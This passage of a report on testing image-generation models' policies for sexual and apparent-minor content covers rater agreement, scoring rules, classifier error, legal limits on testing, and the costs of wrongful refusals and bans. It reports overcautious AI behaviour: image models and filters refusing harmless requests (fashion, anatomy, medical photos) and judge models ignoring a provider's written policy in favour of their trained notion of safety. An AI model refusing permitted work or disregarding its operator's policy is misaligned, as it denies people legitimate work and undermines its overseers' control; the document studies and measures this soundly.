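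Some disagreement will come from reviewers who are tired and rushed. One Dutch reviewer reported going through 120,000 images in one day and thought missing some things was unavoidable. The 2017 coders had no time limit, so their results leave out this source of disagreement.

### The missing study of lawful images

Twelve people produced all the agreement figures above, or thirteen counting the Dutch expert who made the first classifications. They came from two countries and mostly worked for the police. None of the studies reported showing people the same images again later to check whether their answers changed. One of the 2017 coders suspected that her own had, because she seemed to be marking more images as indecent on one occasion than she had the time before.

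The larger gap in the evidence is for lawful images. The coders' "no" and the Dutch "Other" each group holiday snapshots, adult pornography and lawful sexualised images of children together. Two reviewers who both chose "Other" count as agreeing, even if one thought the picture harmless and the other thought it disturbing but legal. The New Zealand ranking exercises covered the lower COPINE levels but used only written descriptions.

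Premise 4, that people can apply the grades consistently, therefore has good support for explicit images of young children but rather weak support at the threshold of illegality. These studies did not directly measure whether people agree on which pictures of apparent minors are suggestive and which are ordinary, a distinction that a provider relies on if it refuses the former and allows the latter.

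A study of how far graders agree near the legal threshold would need pictures from both sides of it, graded by people who could not see each other's votes. Collecting these pictures is legally awkward, because one close to the threshold may turn out to be illegal once someone grades it properly. The researchers in the Netherlands never saw the files, which the police graded on police systems. An image company would probably need a similar arrangement with a police force or a hotline.

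## Testing image models against graded categories

A provider whose output policy has tiers still has to test whether its model follows them. It can use a graded evaluation, in which a tester sends the model a fixed set of requests and rates each picture on a scale. The result depends on who rates the pictures and how the tester turns the grades into a score. When the pictures might show apparent minors, it also depends on what the law allows a tester to produce.

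### From grades to a score

The test requests should include some that the policy allows and some that it forbids. The model answers each one with a picture or a refusal. Human raters or another AI model then grade every picture, and a scoring rule converts the grades into the figure that the tester publishes.

The scoring rule can decide which model looks safer. Suppose two models each answer 100 requests. Model A produces 40 mildly suggestive pictures and nothing worse. Model B produces 15 fully explicit pictures and 85 harmless ones. If any sexual content counts as a failure, A fails 40% of the time and B fails 15%. If only explicit content counts, A never fails and B still fails 15% of the time. If the tester averages grades on a scale from 0 to 3, with mildly suggestive pictures graded 1 and fully explicit ones graded 3, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.45.

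For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people grade 1,500 generated images on a four-level scale. Of these, 250 came from requests for sexual content.

| Grade | What the picture shows | Share of the 250 images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing related to sexual content | 52.4% |
| Mild | A pose, framing or clothing that someone could consider suggestive, without explicit nudity or a sexual act | 9.2% |
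| Moderate | Clearly sexual content, such as partial nudity | 32.4% |
| Extreme | Fully explicit sexual content | 6.0% |

The paper's summary gives the share of unsafe images as 47.6%, which includes those rated "mild". If the 23 "mild" images count as safe, the share falls to 38.4%. If only "extreme" images count as unsafe, it is 6%.

The names of scoring rules can also be misleading. Giakoumoglou and colleagues call their main rule, which counts "mild" as unsafe, "conservative", but in an appendix they use the same word for the opposite rule. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking which grades each one counts as unsafe. Their rates describe five openly available models without a provider's filters, so they are not estimates of what a commercial product would release.

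"Mild" is the grade that matters most for lawful sexualised images, because it is close to the "suggestive" column of the age-by-sexualisation table. But like Microsoft's and Alibaba's scales, this one does not record age, so anywhere from none to all of the 23 mild pictures could be violations.

### Why raters agree about explicit images

At least four of the study's eight raters graded each image. For sexual content, Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on the usual scale. The Dutch police reviewers had a lower kappa for images when they could not see each other's votes, but the study's raters had an easier task.

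Five-sixths of the images came from non-sexual requests, and few of those images were sexual. The sexual requests were deliberately explicit. As a result, most images were plainly harmless or plainly sexual, and only about 60 of the 1,500 were mild. If the raters had split two against two between "safe" and "mild" on all 60 and agreed about everything else, kappa would still have been about 0.86. The published figure is therefore compatible with almost no agreement about suggestive images.

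The definitions also make explicit images easier to grade. Raters can see whether a picture shows nudity or a sexual act. They grade an image "mild" when its connection with sexual content "requires interpretation", and people interpret the same pose differently. The study's results for other categories also suggest that raters agree less when they have to interpret an image. The same raters, looking at the same images, reached a kappa of only 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for harmful stereotypes, where much depends on context.

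Giakoumoglou and colleagues considered explicit content clear enough for a small group of raters to grade reliably, which seems right. A provider testing a rule on suggestive images would need a different set of pictures, most of them close to the boundary, and should expect a lower kappa.

### A borderline grade that counts as safe

The test behind *InGuard*, Alibaba's safety system, has a separate grade for borderline pictures. Grade 0 covers pictures that are not pornographic, and grade 1 covers those that are overly sexual or strongly suggestive but show no explicit exposure. Grade 2 covers pornographic pictures and is the only grade that counts as unsafe.

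The developers collected the middle grade to improve the labelling, because the grader then had to decide whether a doubtful picture was borderline or explicit instead of putting both into one "risky" class. This is a sensible way to label pictures, but in the final score a strongly suggestive picture counts the same as a landscape. If the picture showed an apparent minor, the test would still record a success. Because the image grades do not include apparent age either, nobody could work out afterwards how often this had happened.

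The scale for prompts is stricter than the scale for pictures. A request for lingerie or a strongly suggestive pose is at level 3, which already counts as risky, although a picture that fulfils the request can count as safe.

Refusals also count as safe, so a system that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate. *InGuard* therefore reports a second figure, how often each system blocked or altered harmless requests. This figure covers only cases in which both the prompt and the picture made without safeguards were safe. Refusing a request for a lingerie catalogue would raise the safety rate without counting as a mistake in the second figure.

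The safety rate covers all 10,000 requests in the test, including the harmless ones. With no safeguards, the five models scored between 44% and 57%. A reader who assumed that an unprotected model would score close to zero would therefore overestimate what the safeguards achieved.

### How well programs grade pictures

Human rating is slow and can distress the raters, so most large tests rely on programs. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared the results of three automated moderation systems with their human grades. One system flagged very few images, another flagged many more, and the third was no better than chance at telling sexual images from others. The table shows results for the first two under both scoring rules.

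| Measure | Scoring rule | Cautious system | Broader system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | "Mild" counts as sexual | 98.2% | 64.7% |
| Precision | "Mild" counts as safe | 96.5% | 50.2% |
| Recall | "Mild" counts as sexual | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Recall | "Mild" counts as safe | 44.4% | 81.5% |

Each system gave the same answers under both rules. Changing what counted as a correct answer raised the cautious system's recall by 14 percentage points.

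Based on the percentages, the cautious system flagged about 57 images, one of them mild. The broader system flagged about 201, including 29 mild ones and 71 that the human raters had called safe. The cautious system therefore caught about 2% of the mild images, and the broader system caught about 48%. A provider with a rule on suggestive pictures would most want these two percentages, which neither recall figure shows.

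A program can grade images well and still have low recall. Given one sexual and one non-sexual image at random, the cautious system gave the sexual one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 83% for the broader system. The cautious system missed so many sexual images because the researchers counted an image as flagged only if its score reached 0.5. A provider could lower that cut-off and catch more images with the same program, but it would also get more false positives. Testers should publish the cut-off along with the result.

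In the *InGuard* test, a judging model graded every picture. The developers checked roughly 1,000 of its labels by hand and found more than 98% of them correct. That is accurate enough to show that safeguards helped a great deal, but barely accurate enough to compare one set of safeguards with another. The protected systems all had safety rates between 97% and 99%, and the largest gap between them was about 1.6 percentage points. Labelling mistakes could account for a gap of that size unless they affected both systems equally. The judging model also had instructions to treat blurred or partly hidden content as harmless, so its mistakes are probably more often missed violations than false alarms.

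### Age, sex and skin tone

An overall accuracy figure is especially misleading for age. Suppose a program's estimates scatter around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. It would place 37% of 17-year-olds at 18 or older, but only about 0.4% of 10-year-olds. If a test set contained mostly young children and middle-aged adults, the program would have a high overall accuracy despite its errors with 17-year-olds.

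A provider can allow for this error by treating everyone who appears to be under 25 as of uncertain age. In the same example, fewer than one 17-year-old in 200 would then pass as clearly adult, but the program would also class nearly two-thirds of 24-year-olds and about one 30-year-old in 20 as uncertain. Under the age-by-sexualisation table, the model could still produce ordinary pictures of those adults but would refuse suggestive ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a policy decision. The test should show how large it is by reporting errors in narrow age bands on both sides of 18.

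Errors can also differ by sex and skin tone. If a classifier gave a woman in a swimsuit a higher score for "racy" content than a man in similar clothing, the model would refuse more harmless pictures of women. If it judged age less accurately in people with darker skin, it would wrongly refuse more adults in that group and miss more minors. An overall average could hide both problems. To find them, a tester can compare pictures of adults with the same pose, clothing and framing that differ only in the person's sex or skin tone.

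Comparing the program's grades with human grades may not reveal a bias, because the raters may share it. The eight raters in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, five men and three women, all had a Greek cultural background. Such a group may agree partly because its members have similar ideas about which clothes or poses are suggestive.

### Judges that keep to their own rules

A judging model also has to apply the provider's policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, point out that "risky content" has no universal definition and that whoever deploys an image model defines it. Yet they test their own safeguard with publicly available detectors, which apply their builders' definitions. These detectors are convenient for comparing methods, but they don't show whether a model follows a particular company's rules.

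Replacing the detector with a general-purpose judging model and a written policy may not solve the problem. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judging models a safety policy and asked them whether text requests were safe, then changed the policy. One version made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. Another made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, including neutral requests for information.

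On a set of 779 items in four languages, the new policies should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges reversed about 5% on average. When the researchers removed the policy, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points. The judges seemed to be using the definition of safety they had learned in training, which happened to match the original policy.

The judges could follow unusual instructions in other cases. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted sports-related requests correctly. Renaming the categories from "safe" and "unsafe" to "1" and "2", with the same definitions, more than doubled how often the judges changed their verdicts. The difficulty seems to come more from the models' existing concept of safety than from a general failure to follow instructions.

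Alloula and colleagues tested text, and judges of pictures may behave differently. Still, an output policy for lawful sexualised images requires this kind of departure from a general rule. It might allow a lingerie picture of a clearly adult model and refuse a suggestive picture of a fully clothed teenager. A judge that relied on nudity could get both wrong, and its high agreement with people on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

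A tester can check for this by having the judge grade the same lawful pictures under two policies that should produce different verdicts, and counting how many verdicts change. It may be safer still to have the judge record apparent age, pose, framing and exposure separately, and use a simple program to look up the tier. If the policy changed, the tester could then edit the program instead of relying on the judge to apply the new policy.

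### What the law lets a tester make

Most of these checks can use pictures of adults. Testing the rules on apparent minors is much harder, because a model that fails may produce an illegal image.

When the UK government announced a change to the law in November 2025, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing CSAM, even to test a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

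Limiting a test to lawful sexualised images may not avoid these offences, because a tester cannot know what a model will produce. A request for a lawful picture might return one that a jury would consider indecent, and the risk grows as the test gets closer to the threshold of illegality. The images that graders find hardest to classify are therefore also the most awkward to test.

Under a UK scheme, "authorised testers" could examine models before release, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. PublicTechnology named AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF as possible testers. Besides images of children, the scheme covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to Hanson (2025) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

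Parliament included the scheme in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the relevant sections came into force on 29 June. The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to create it. The offences covered include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a model adapted to generate them, and creating a purported intimate image of an adult. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions.

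These sections do not protect testers until regulations create the defence and the Secretary of State then authorises them to test. A company that started generating test images just because the Act had come into force would be taking a serious risk.

The scheme also fits lawful images imperfectly, because the Act defines its purpose by reference to material that could be criminal. An authorised tester looking for CSAM would probably also find many suggestive but lawful pictures, and could usefully count them. A tester interested only in the lawful pictures would have to explain why the work needed an authorisation. The conditions of an authorisation could also limit what the test measures. For example, if testers had to delete every image immediately, a second rater could not grade it later.

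American case law offers testers little protection. In *Anderegg*, a federal district court dismissed the charge of possessing generated images at home but let the production and distribution charges go ahead, and the Seventh Circuit later upheld the dismissal. A company that generates test images could face the same kind of production charge. The 2002 Supreme Court ruling on images of invented children would not protect tests that edit photographs of real, identifiable children. Without explicit legal protection, an American company has good reason not to generate such images, even for testing.

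### What the lawful substitutes miss

Testers can learn a good deal without making a doubtful image, but each substitute leaves out part of the question.

A prompt-only test sends requests to the text classifier with image generation switched off and records which ones the classifier would have refused. The provider can run this test safely, but an outside tester using the public product usually can't, because every request that gets past the classifier produces an image.

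A provider can learn little about the finished images from even a perfect prompt-only test. In the *InGuard* benchmark, between 31% and 77% of the prompts labelled pornographic led to a pornographic picture, depending on the model. Between 0.1% and 0.5% of the prompts without that label also led to one, and a prompt-only test would miss all of those pictures. The provider also can't use such a test to assess edits to uploaded photographs.

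Another approach is to test age and sexualisation separately. The tester measures how well the model estimates age in non-sexual photographs of people whose ages are known, and how well it grades poses and exposure in pictures of adults. Both sets can be lawful, large and varied.

Separate tests of age recognition and suggestiveness are good at finding a weak component, but they can't establish that the whole system works. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of minors as minors and 90% of suggestive pictures as suggestive. If both rates held for suggestive pictures of minors, it would get both judgments right in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how often the two kinds of mistake fell on the same pictures. But the rates might not hold. Make-up, adult clothing or a posed expression could make a teenager look older, so age estimation might be worst in the pictures where it matters. A classifier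 that has learned what "suggestive" means from pictures of adults may also misread the same pose in a child.

Stopping the model partway through generation may not avoid the legal problem. Image models usually start from random noise and refine it in steps, and *InGuard* can check the picture about halfway. But in an example its developers show, the scene is recognisable well before that point. English law may also not distinguish an unfinished file from a picture. The 2026 Act's provisions on image deletion orders, for instance, treat stored data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph. A tester should get legal advice before relying on this method.

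The remaining option is for the provider to send its classifier to a police force or hotline that may lawfully hold the images. That body runs the classifier on its own collection and returns only the totals. The Dutch agreement study used a similar arrangement. This is the only substitute that tests a classifier on real examples from both sides of the threshold.

Those examples are mostly photographs, though, and a classifier may do worse on generated pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues think this probably explains some of the errors they found, because developers are likely to have trained moderation systems mainly on real-world images. Police also label images under their own rules on doubtful ages, which differ from a provider's. Because the provider never sees the pictures, it may learn that its classifier missed 8% of them but not why. The arrangement tests only the classifier, so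 it doesn't measure how often the image model produces such pictures.

### What a sound report would contain

A useful report gives the number of images at each grade before applying any scoring rule. Readers with a different policy can then choose their own cut-off, as they can with the four grades from Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The report should count images of adults separately from images of figures of uncertain age, since the same grade leads to different responses for the two groups. Where the law prevents testing on apparent minors, the report should say which substitute the tester used.

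Each grade also needs enough images for a reliable estimate. Only 15 of the 250 images from sexual requests were extreme. If a classifier caught 12 of 15 such images, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Similarly, a model that produces no violations in 300 attempts could still have a true violation rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 per million requests.

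Image models can answer the same request with different pictures, so one attempt per request is not enough. If a request leads to a violation one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and ten attempts will still miss it about 35% of the time. *InGuard*'s developers used one fixed random starting point for all their images, which makes the test easier to repeat but doesn't measure this variation.

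Researchers should report agreement between raters for each boundary between grades. For example, suppose two raters grade 100 pictures and agree that 60 are safe, 4 are mild and 20 are explicit. On the other 16, one says "safe" and the other "mild". Their overall kappa is 0.67, which most researchers would call substantial. If the 20 explicit pictures are removed, kappa for the remaining 80 falls to 0.22, although the raters' grades haven't changed. Their agreement on the explicit pictures had hidden how often they disagreed about where suggestiveness begins.

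The tester has to calculate agreement on pictures close to the boundary, ideally ones chosen for this purpose before anybody grades them. Merging "mild" and "explicit" into one category and recalculating kappa, which would give 0.63 in the example, is not enough because the easy pictures remain in the set.

Finally, the report should show wrong refusals alongside missed violations, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests break the policy. A filter that refuses nothing misses all 50 violations but is still right 95% of the time. A filter that refuses all 50, along with 50 harmless requests, has the same accuracy. The harmless requests should include difficult ones, such as swimwear, anatomy and family photographs, as they do in benchmarks designed to measure wrongful refusal. A filter that wrongly refuses 1% of all harmless requests might still refuse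 half of the anatomy diagrams, which a single average would not show.

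## What overbroad blocking costs

Premise 5 in the case for refusing lawful sexualised images is that the downsides of wrong refusals are acceptable. Whether that is true depends heavily on how rare violations are. If they are rare, a filter that seems accurate in testing can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones in everyday use.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose users send an image model 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rule. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of the 1,000 violations. If it also flags 1% of harmless requests, it blocks 99,990 requests that the provider meant to allow, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct.

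These numbers are only an illustration. The table shows how the result changes with them.

| Requests that break the rule | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
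| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |

A filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, rises as much when violations become ten times as common as when the false positive rate falls to a tenth. But the filter still blocks about 100,000 harmless requests in the first case, compared with about 10,000 in the second. Precision can therefore improve just because more people are misusing the model, with no benefit to honest users. Better recall would hardly raise precision here, since catching all 1,000 violations would increase it only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

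A false positive rate near 1% is realistic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that the image generator launched in March 2025, with its full system of safeguards, wrongly refused 0.7% of test prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. OpenAI now counts more than 3 billion new images a week, according to JOPR's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. The model and its filters have changed since 2025, but the same rate would mean roughly 20 million wrong refusals a week.

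### When a refusal is worth it

A low share of correct blocks does not prove that a filter is too strict, because a miss may be much worse than a wrong refusal. Let p be the probability that a request breaks the rule, C_block the cost of refusing a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting a violation through. Refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. The expected cost of allowing the request is p × C_miss. Refusing is the better choice when

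p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a provider should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore refuse a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The filter in the first row of the table narrowly fails this test. Its 950 correct blocks justify up to 94,050 wrong refusals, but it made 99,990. The provider still shouldn't switch it off, because some of the flagged requests will have a much higher chance than 1% of breaking the rule. By raising the cut-off, the provider can keep refusing those requests and let the others through.

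The refusal rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on examples of which half are violations, and 99% of the examples with a certain score are violations. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is a violation, a request with that score has just under a 1% chance of being one. A provider that treated the scores as probabilities and refused everything above 1% would refuse some requests with about a one-in-a-million chance of being violations.

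The harm from wrong refusals and misses also varies by request, so no single cut-off for "sexual content" can suit them all. Refusing a nurse an anatomy diagram might do ten times as much harm as an ordinary refusal does to a hobbyist, which would raise the threshold for refusing from 1% to about 9%. When a rule only enforces a company's taste, as with suggestive pictures of people who are plainly adults, a miss may be no worse than a wrong refusal, in which case the threshold is 50%.

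Missing a violation at the prompt is also less serious if the provider checks the finished image. If that later check catches nine in ten of the violations the prompt check missed, the weight given to a miss at the prompt falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold again rises to about 9%. Requests for illegal images are an exception, because making such an image can be a crime even if the user never sees it.

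### Refusals, bans and reports

A provider can refuse a request, ban the user or report them to the authorities, and each action needs its own threshold because mistakes do different amounts of harm. A wrong refusal may waste a minute, while a wrong ban can take away a tool somebody uses for work. A ban also adds less protection than a refusal, because a model that is already refusing a user's requests will usually refuse the next one too. Suppose a wrong ban does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and leaving a violator's account open does 500 times as much. The threshold for a ban is then 1,000/1,500, or 67%, compared with 1% for a refusal.

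A report can lead to a police investigation of an innocent person. But if an uploaded photograph seems to show the abuse of a real child, failing to report it could leave the child with the abuser. Police can also check the facts and clear people, which a moderator looking at one picture cannot do. The threshold for reporting such a photograph could therefore reasonably be lower than for a permanent ban. For a picture of an invented child, there is usually nobody to rescue, so the threshold for a report should be higher. Companies don't always have a choice, because the law requires American companies to report CSAM they find.

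Unlike a refusal, a ban also depends on how likely it is that the user meant to break the rule. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* recounts how Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive. Google was right that the dataset contained CSAM, but by this account Russo had not known that. He reported it to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he still could not get into his accounts for months.

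Wrong flags also accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of pictures, someone who makes 200 harmless pictures a year has an 18% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. Often they aren't, because one person's pictures tend to be similar. A classifier that flags one of a swimwear designer's pictures may flag most of them. Repeated flags are usually a reason to look more closely at an account, but hers would mostly reflect her job.

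Some companies leave themselves little room for gradual penalties. Runway, a video and image company, promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to permanently ban anyone who violates its rule against sexual content involving children, and to report violations to NCMEC "where appropriate". A permanent ban is easy to defend once a person has confirmed the violation, but the policy leaves no smaller penalty for a doubtful case.

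Using a classifier's score to decide what a person reviews first is safer than using it to block images. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI recommends to developers, assigns each file a review priority. A wrong score then wastes some of a moderator's time, provided the moderator can recognise the mistake.

### Photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, known in the press only as Mark, photographed an infection in his toddler's genital area to track its progress. His wife then arranged a video appointment, and a nurse asked them to send pictures in advance. Mark's phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google's procedure was for a human moderator to then check flagged files. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account, as The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the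 doctor* (2022) recounts.

Mark lost more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and could not receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account.

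The same thing happened a day later to Cassio, a father in Houston who had taken pictures at his paediatrician's request. Police quickly cleared him after he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he did not get his account back either.

The investigation of Mark may have been much shorter than the nearly ten months reported in The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The police had searched his account within a week of the photographs, and ten months is roughly how long he waited for the letter telling him about the search.

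Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations said the company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers could recognise medical conditions, but that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. A later search of his account had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a family moment he had filmed. The newspaper's reporter, who saw the photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit and only the context made them innocent.

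Given only the pictures, it was reasonable to stop and check. Google's worse mistake was leaving its penalties in place after the police had read the evidence and cleared both men, when the probability that either had done anything wrong was very low. Both boys also remained in the official count of "over 4,260 potential new child victims" that NCMEC's tipline had passed on in 2021, so a mistaken report can make the system that produced it look more successful.

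Nobody outside Google knows how common such cases are. EFF, an American digital rights group, guessed from the amount of content Google scans that there could be hundreds or thousands. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* counts over a million reports and about 270,000 suspended accounts in half a year. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 270 wrongful suspensions. Google claims an "incredibly low false positive rate" for matching files against confirmed CSAM, but the fathers' photographs were new images that a classifier had flagged.

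The same problem could arise when somebody uploads a medical photograph to an image model. OpenAI, for instance, runs a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on uploaded pictures to find CSAM that is not yet on any hash list. A company that buys such a tool usually can't find out how often it is wrong, or whether its errors vary with gender and skin tone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Model cards, which describe how a model works and performs, could give buyers this information. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists one for the company's own CSAM image classifier.

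### How a filter removed women

A provider can also block too much before anyone uses the model, by filtering its training images. For its image model DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and set the cut-off to catch as many as possible. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) estimates that this removed about 5% of the data, most of which had not broken OpenAI's content policy.

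To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered ones. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. When asked for a chief executive, it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered model favoured men less strongly. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the number of women mentioned for each man fell by about 9%.

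OpenAI suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, or that the classifiers may have been biased. In either case, the filter removed many harmless pictures of women. An article in the AI Incident Database calls the result "erasure". This kind of overblocking is harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets a picture.

The company largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight during training to the kinds of picture the filter had made rarer. If a picture seemed four times as likely to come from the unfiltered set as from the filtered one, it counted four times. This reduced the change in the frequency of both words to about 1%. For the next model, OpenAI relied less on broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits this with reducing the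 bias against generating women. Much of the harm had come from an imprecise filter, so the company could remove explicit images and still keep women in the data.

### Who loses harmless pictures

Swimwear and lingerie sellers have complained publicly about refusals. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum about the image model, one user calls the model unusable for legitimate fashion advertising, and another reports that it blocked a picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. The seller who started the thread *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* had used the model for months in place of expensive photo shoots, until it suddenly began rejecting similar pictures. These complaints show that the losses are real, but they can't be used to estimate how widespread the losses are because satisfied users rarely post on such forums.

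Besides blocking fashion pictures, overbroad filters can stop adults who look young from editing ordinary photographs of themselves. For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI built a classifier to decide whether an uploaded photograph showed a realistic child, and tuned it to answer "child" in doubtful cases. On nearly 4,000 test images, it correctly identified 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults. At launch the company refused all edits to photographs of realistic children, so an adult misclassified as a child could not change the background of her own portrait. The policy also blocked harmless edits to photographs that did show children, such as a mother making the sky bluer in a beach photograph of her family.

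In this test, 80% of the "child" labels were correct, but realistic images of children outnumbered those of adults. If only 1 in 20 uploaded photographs showed a child, and the classifier labelled a fifth of the adults as children, about four in five of its "child" labels would be wrong.

Overbroad blocking denies artists images that are not sexual. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. This is one refusal in one test, and a game designer can draw the map by hand. A painter of nudes will be refused far more often.

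A provider should not combine simple detectors carelessly. A system that blocked every picture containing both nudity and a child would refuse pictures of breastfeeding, although nobody in them is sexualised. A lesson on puberty needs diagrams of adolescents' bodies. A teacher can usually find one in a textbook, so a refusal does little harm, but a health worker preparing material in a language with few textbooks has no such substitute.

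### Benchmarks of wrongful refusal

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of whether image models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers started mostly with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse. They had one of Google's Gemini models turn these into requests for pictures and remove any that had become harmful. People who checked samples of the rest agreed that more than 92% were harmless in every category. To keep the test difficult, the researchers gave each request to another model eight times and kept those it refused often enough. This left 4,600 requests in nine categories, including sexual content.

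The test used a sample of 200 requests per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL·E 3. The table shows how many harmless requests each system refused.

| System | All nine categories | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% |
| DALL·E 3, through the developer interface | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| DALL·E 3, on the web | 51.7% | 36.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% |

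Systems that responded safely to harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (the maximum is 1). The results for sexual content, however, suggest that a system can be about as safe with fewer wrong refusals. Imagen 3 refused every harmful sexual request and DALL·E 3's developer version refused 98.5% of them, but Imagen 3 wrongly refused twice as many harmless ones.

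When the harmless pictures that DALL·E 3 made in response to harmful requests are counted as safe, it failed on only one more harmful request than Imagen 3. Imagen 3, however, refused 68 more harmless requests out of 200. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, Imagen 3's extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 68 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A difference of one request is too small to establish that ratio reliably, but the comparison illustrates how the threshold rule could apply to a choice between real systems.

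The two versions of DALL·E 3 differ a great deal, though they are nominally one model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same safeguards in both but set a stricter policy for the general public. A high refusal rate is weak evidence of caution, because in the illegal activities category two of the systems refused more harmless requests than harmful ones.

The researchers chose requests that are hard for models, so these percentages don't estimate how often models wrongly refuse everyday requests. The percentages also depend on what counts as harmless. The benchmark treats sex education as acceptable, so a company that bans every sexual subject would regard some of the refusals as correct. The systems date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones.

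*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (October 2026) reports the most recent results, from an experimental filter that can stop an image while the model is still forming it. The paper adapts the filter with 200 of the benchmark's requests and tests it on the other 1,600. It concludes that this small amount of adaptation can prevent wrong refusals, though some remained, particularly with Stable Diffusion 3.5. A filter adapted to part of a benchmark has an advantage on the rest, so it could do worse with real users' requests.

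In OpenAI's 2025 figures, the rate of wrong refusals depends heavily on which requests are tested. The system wrongly refused 0.7% of everyday prompts, but 14.4% of the acceptable requests in a set based on testers' attempts to provoke it. For erotic content, the rate was 12% in a human-written set and 14% in a synthetic one. OpenAI also published results with and without one layer of protection, in which the chat model itself can refuse. In the testers' set, this layer raised the share of safe results by 1.6 percentage points and the share of wrong refusals by 8.5 points. If both figures cover the same number of requests, the layer added about five wrong refusals for each additional violation it stopped. If a violation counts 99 times as much as a wrong refusal, that trade is easily worthwhile, at least in a set with so many violations.

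Readers cannot repeat this calculation for some of OpenAI's newer models, because their system cards give no rate of wrong refusals. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards caught 96.1% of the images that broke OpenAI's policy. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a model released in September 2026, reports that about 1% of test prompts led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through. Both tests used only prompts designed to produce violations, so neither could have measured wrong refusals.

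### When the cost of a refusal is small

People who favour strict filters can accept all of these figures and still argue that the two mistakes are not comparable. Someone who is refused a harmless picture loses a little time, and can take a photograph or try another model. A sexualised picture of a child can spread without limit, and nobody can remove every copy.

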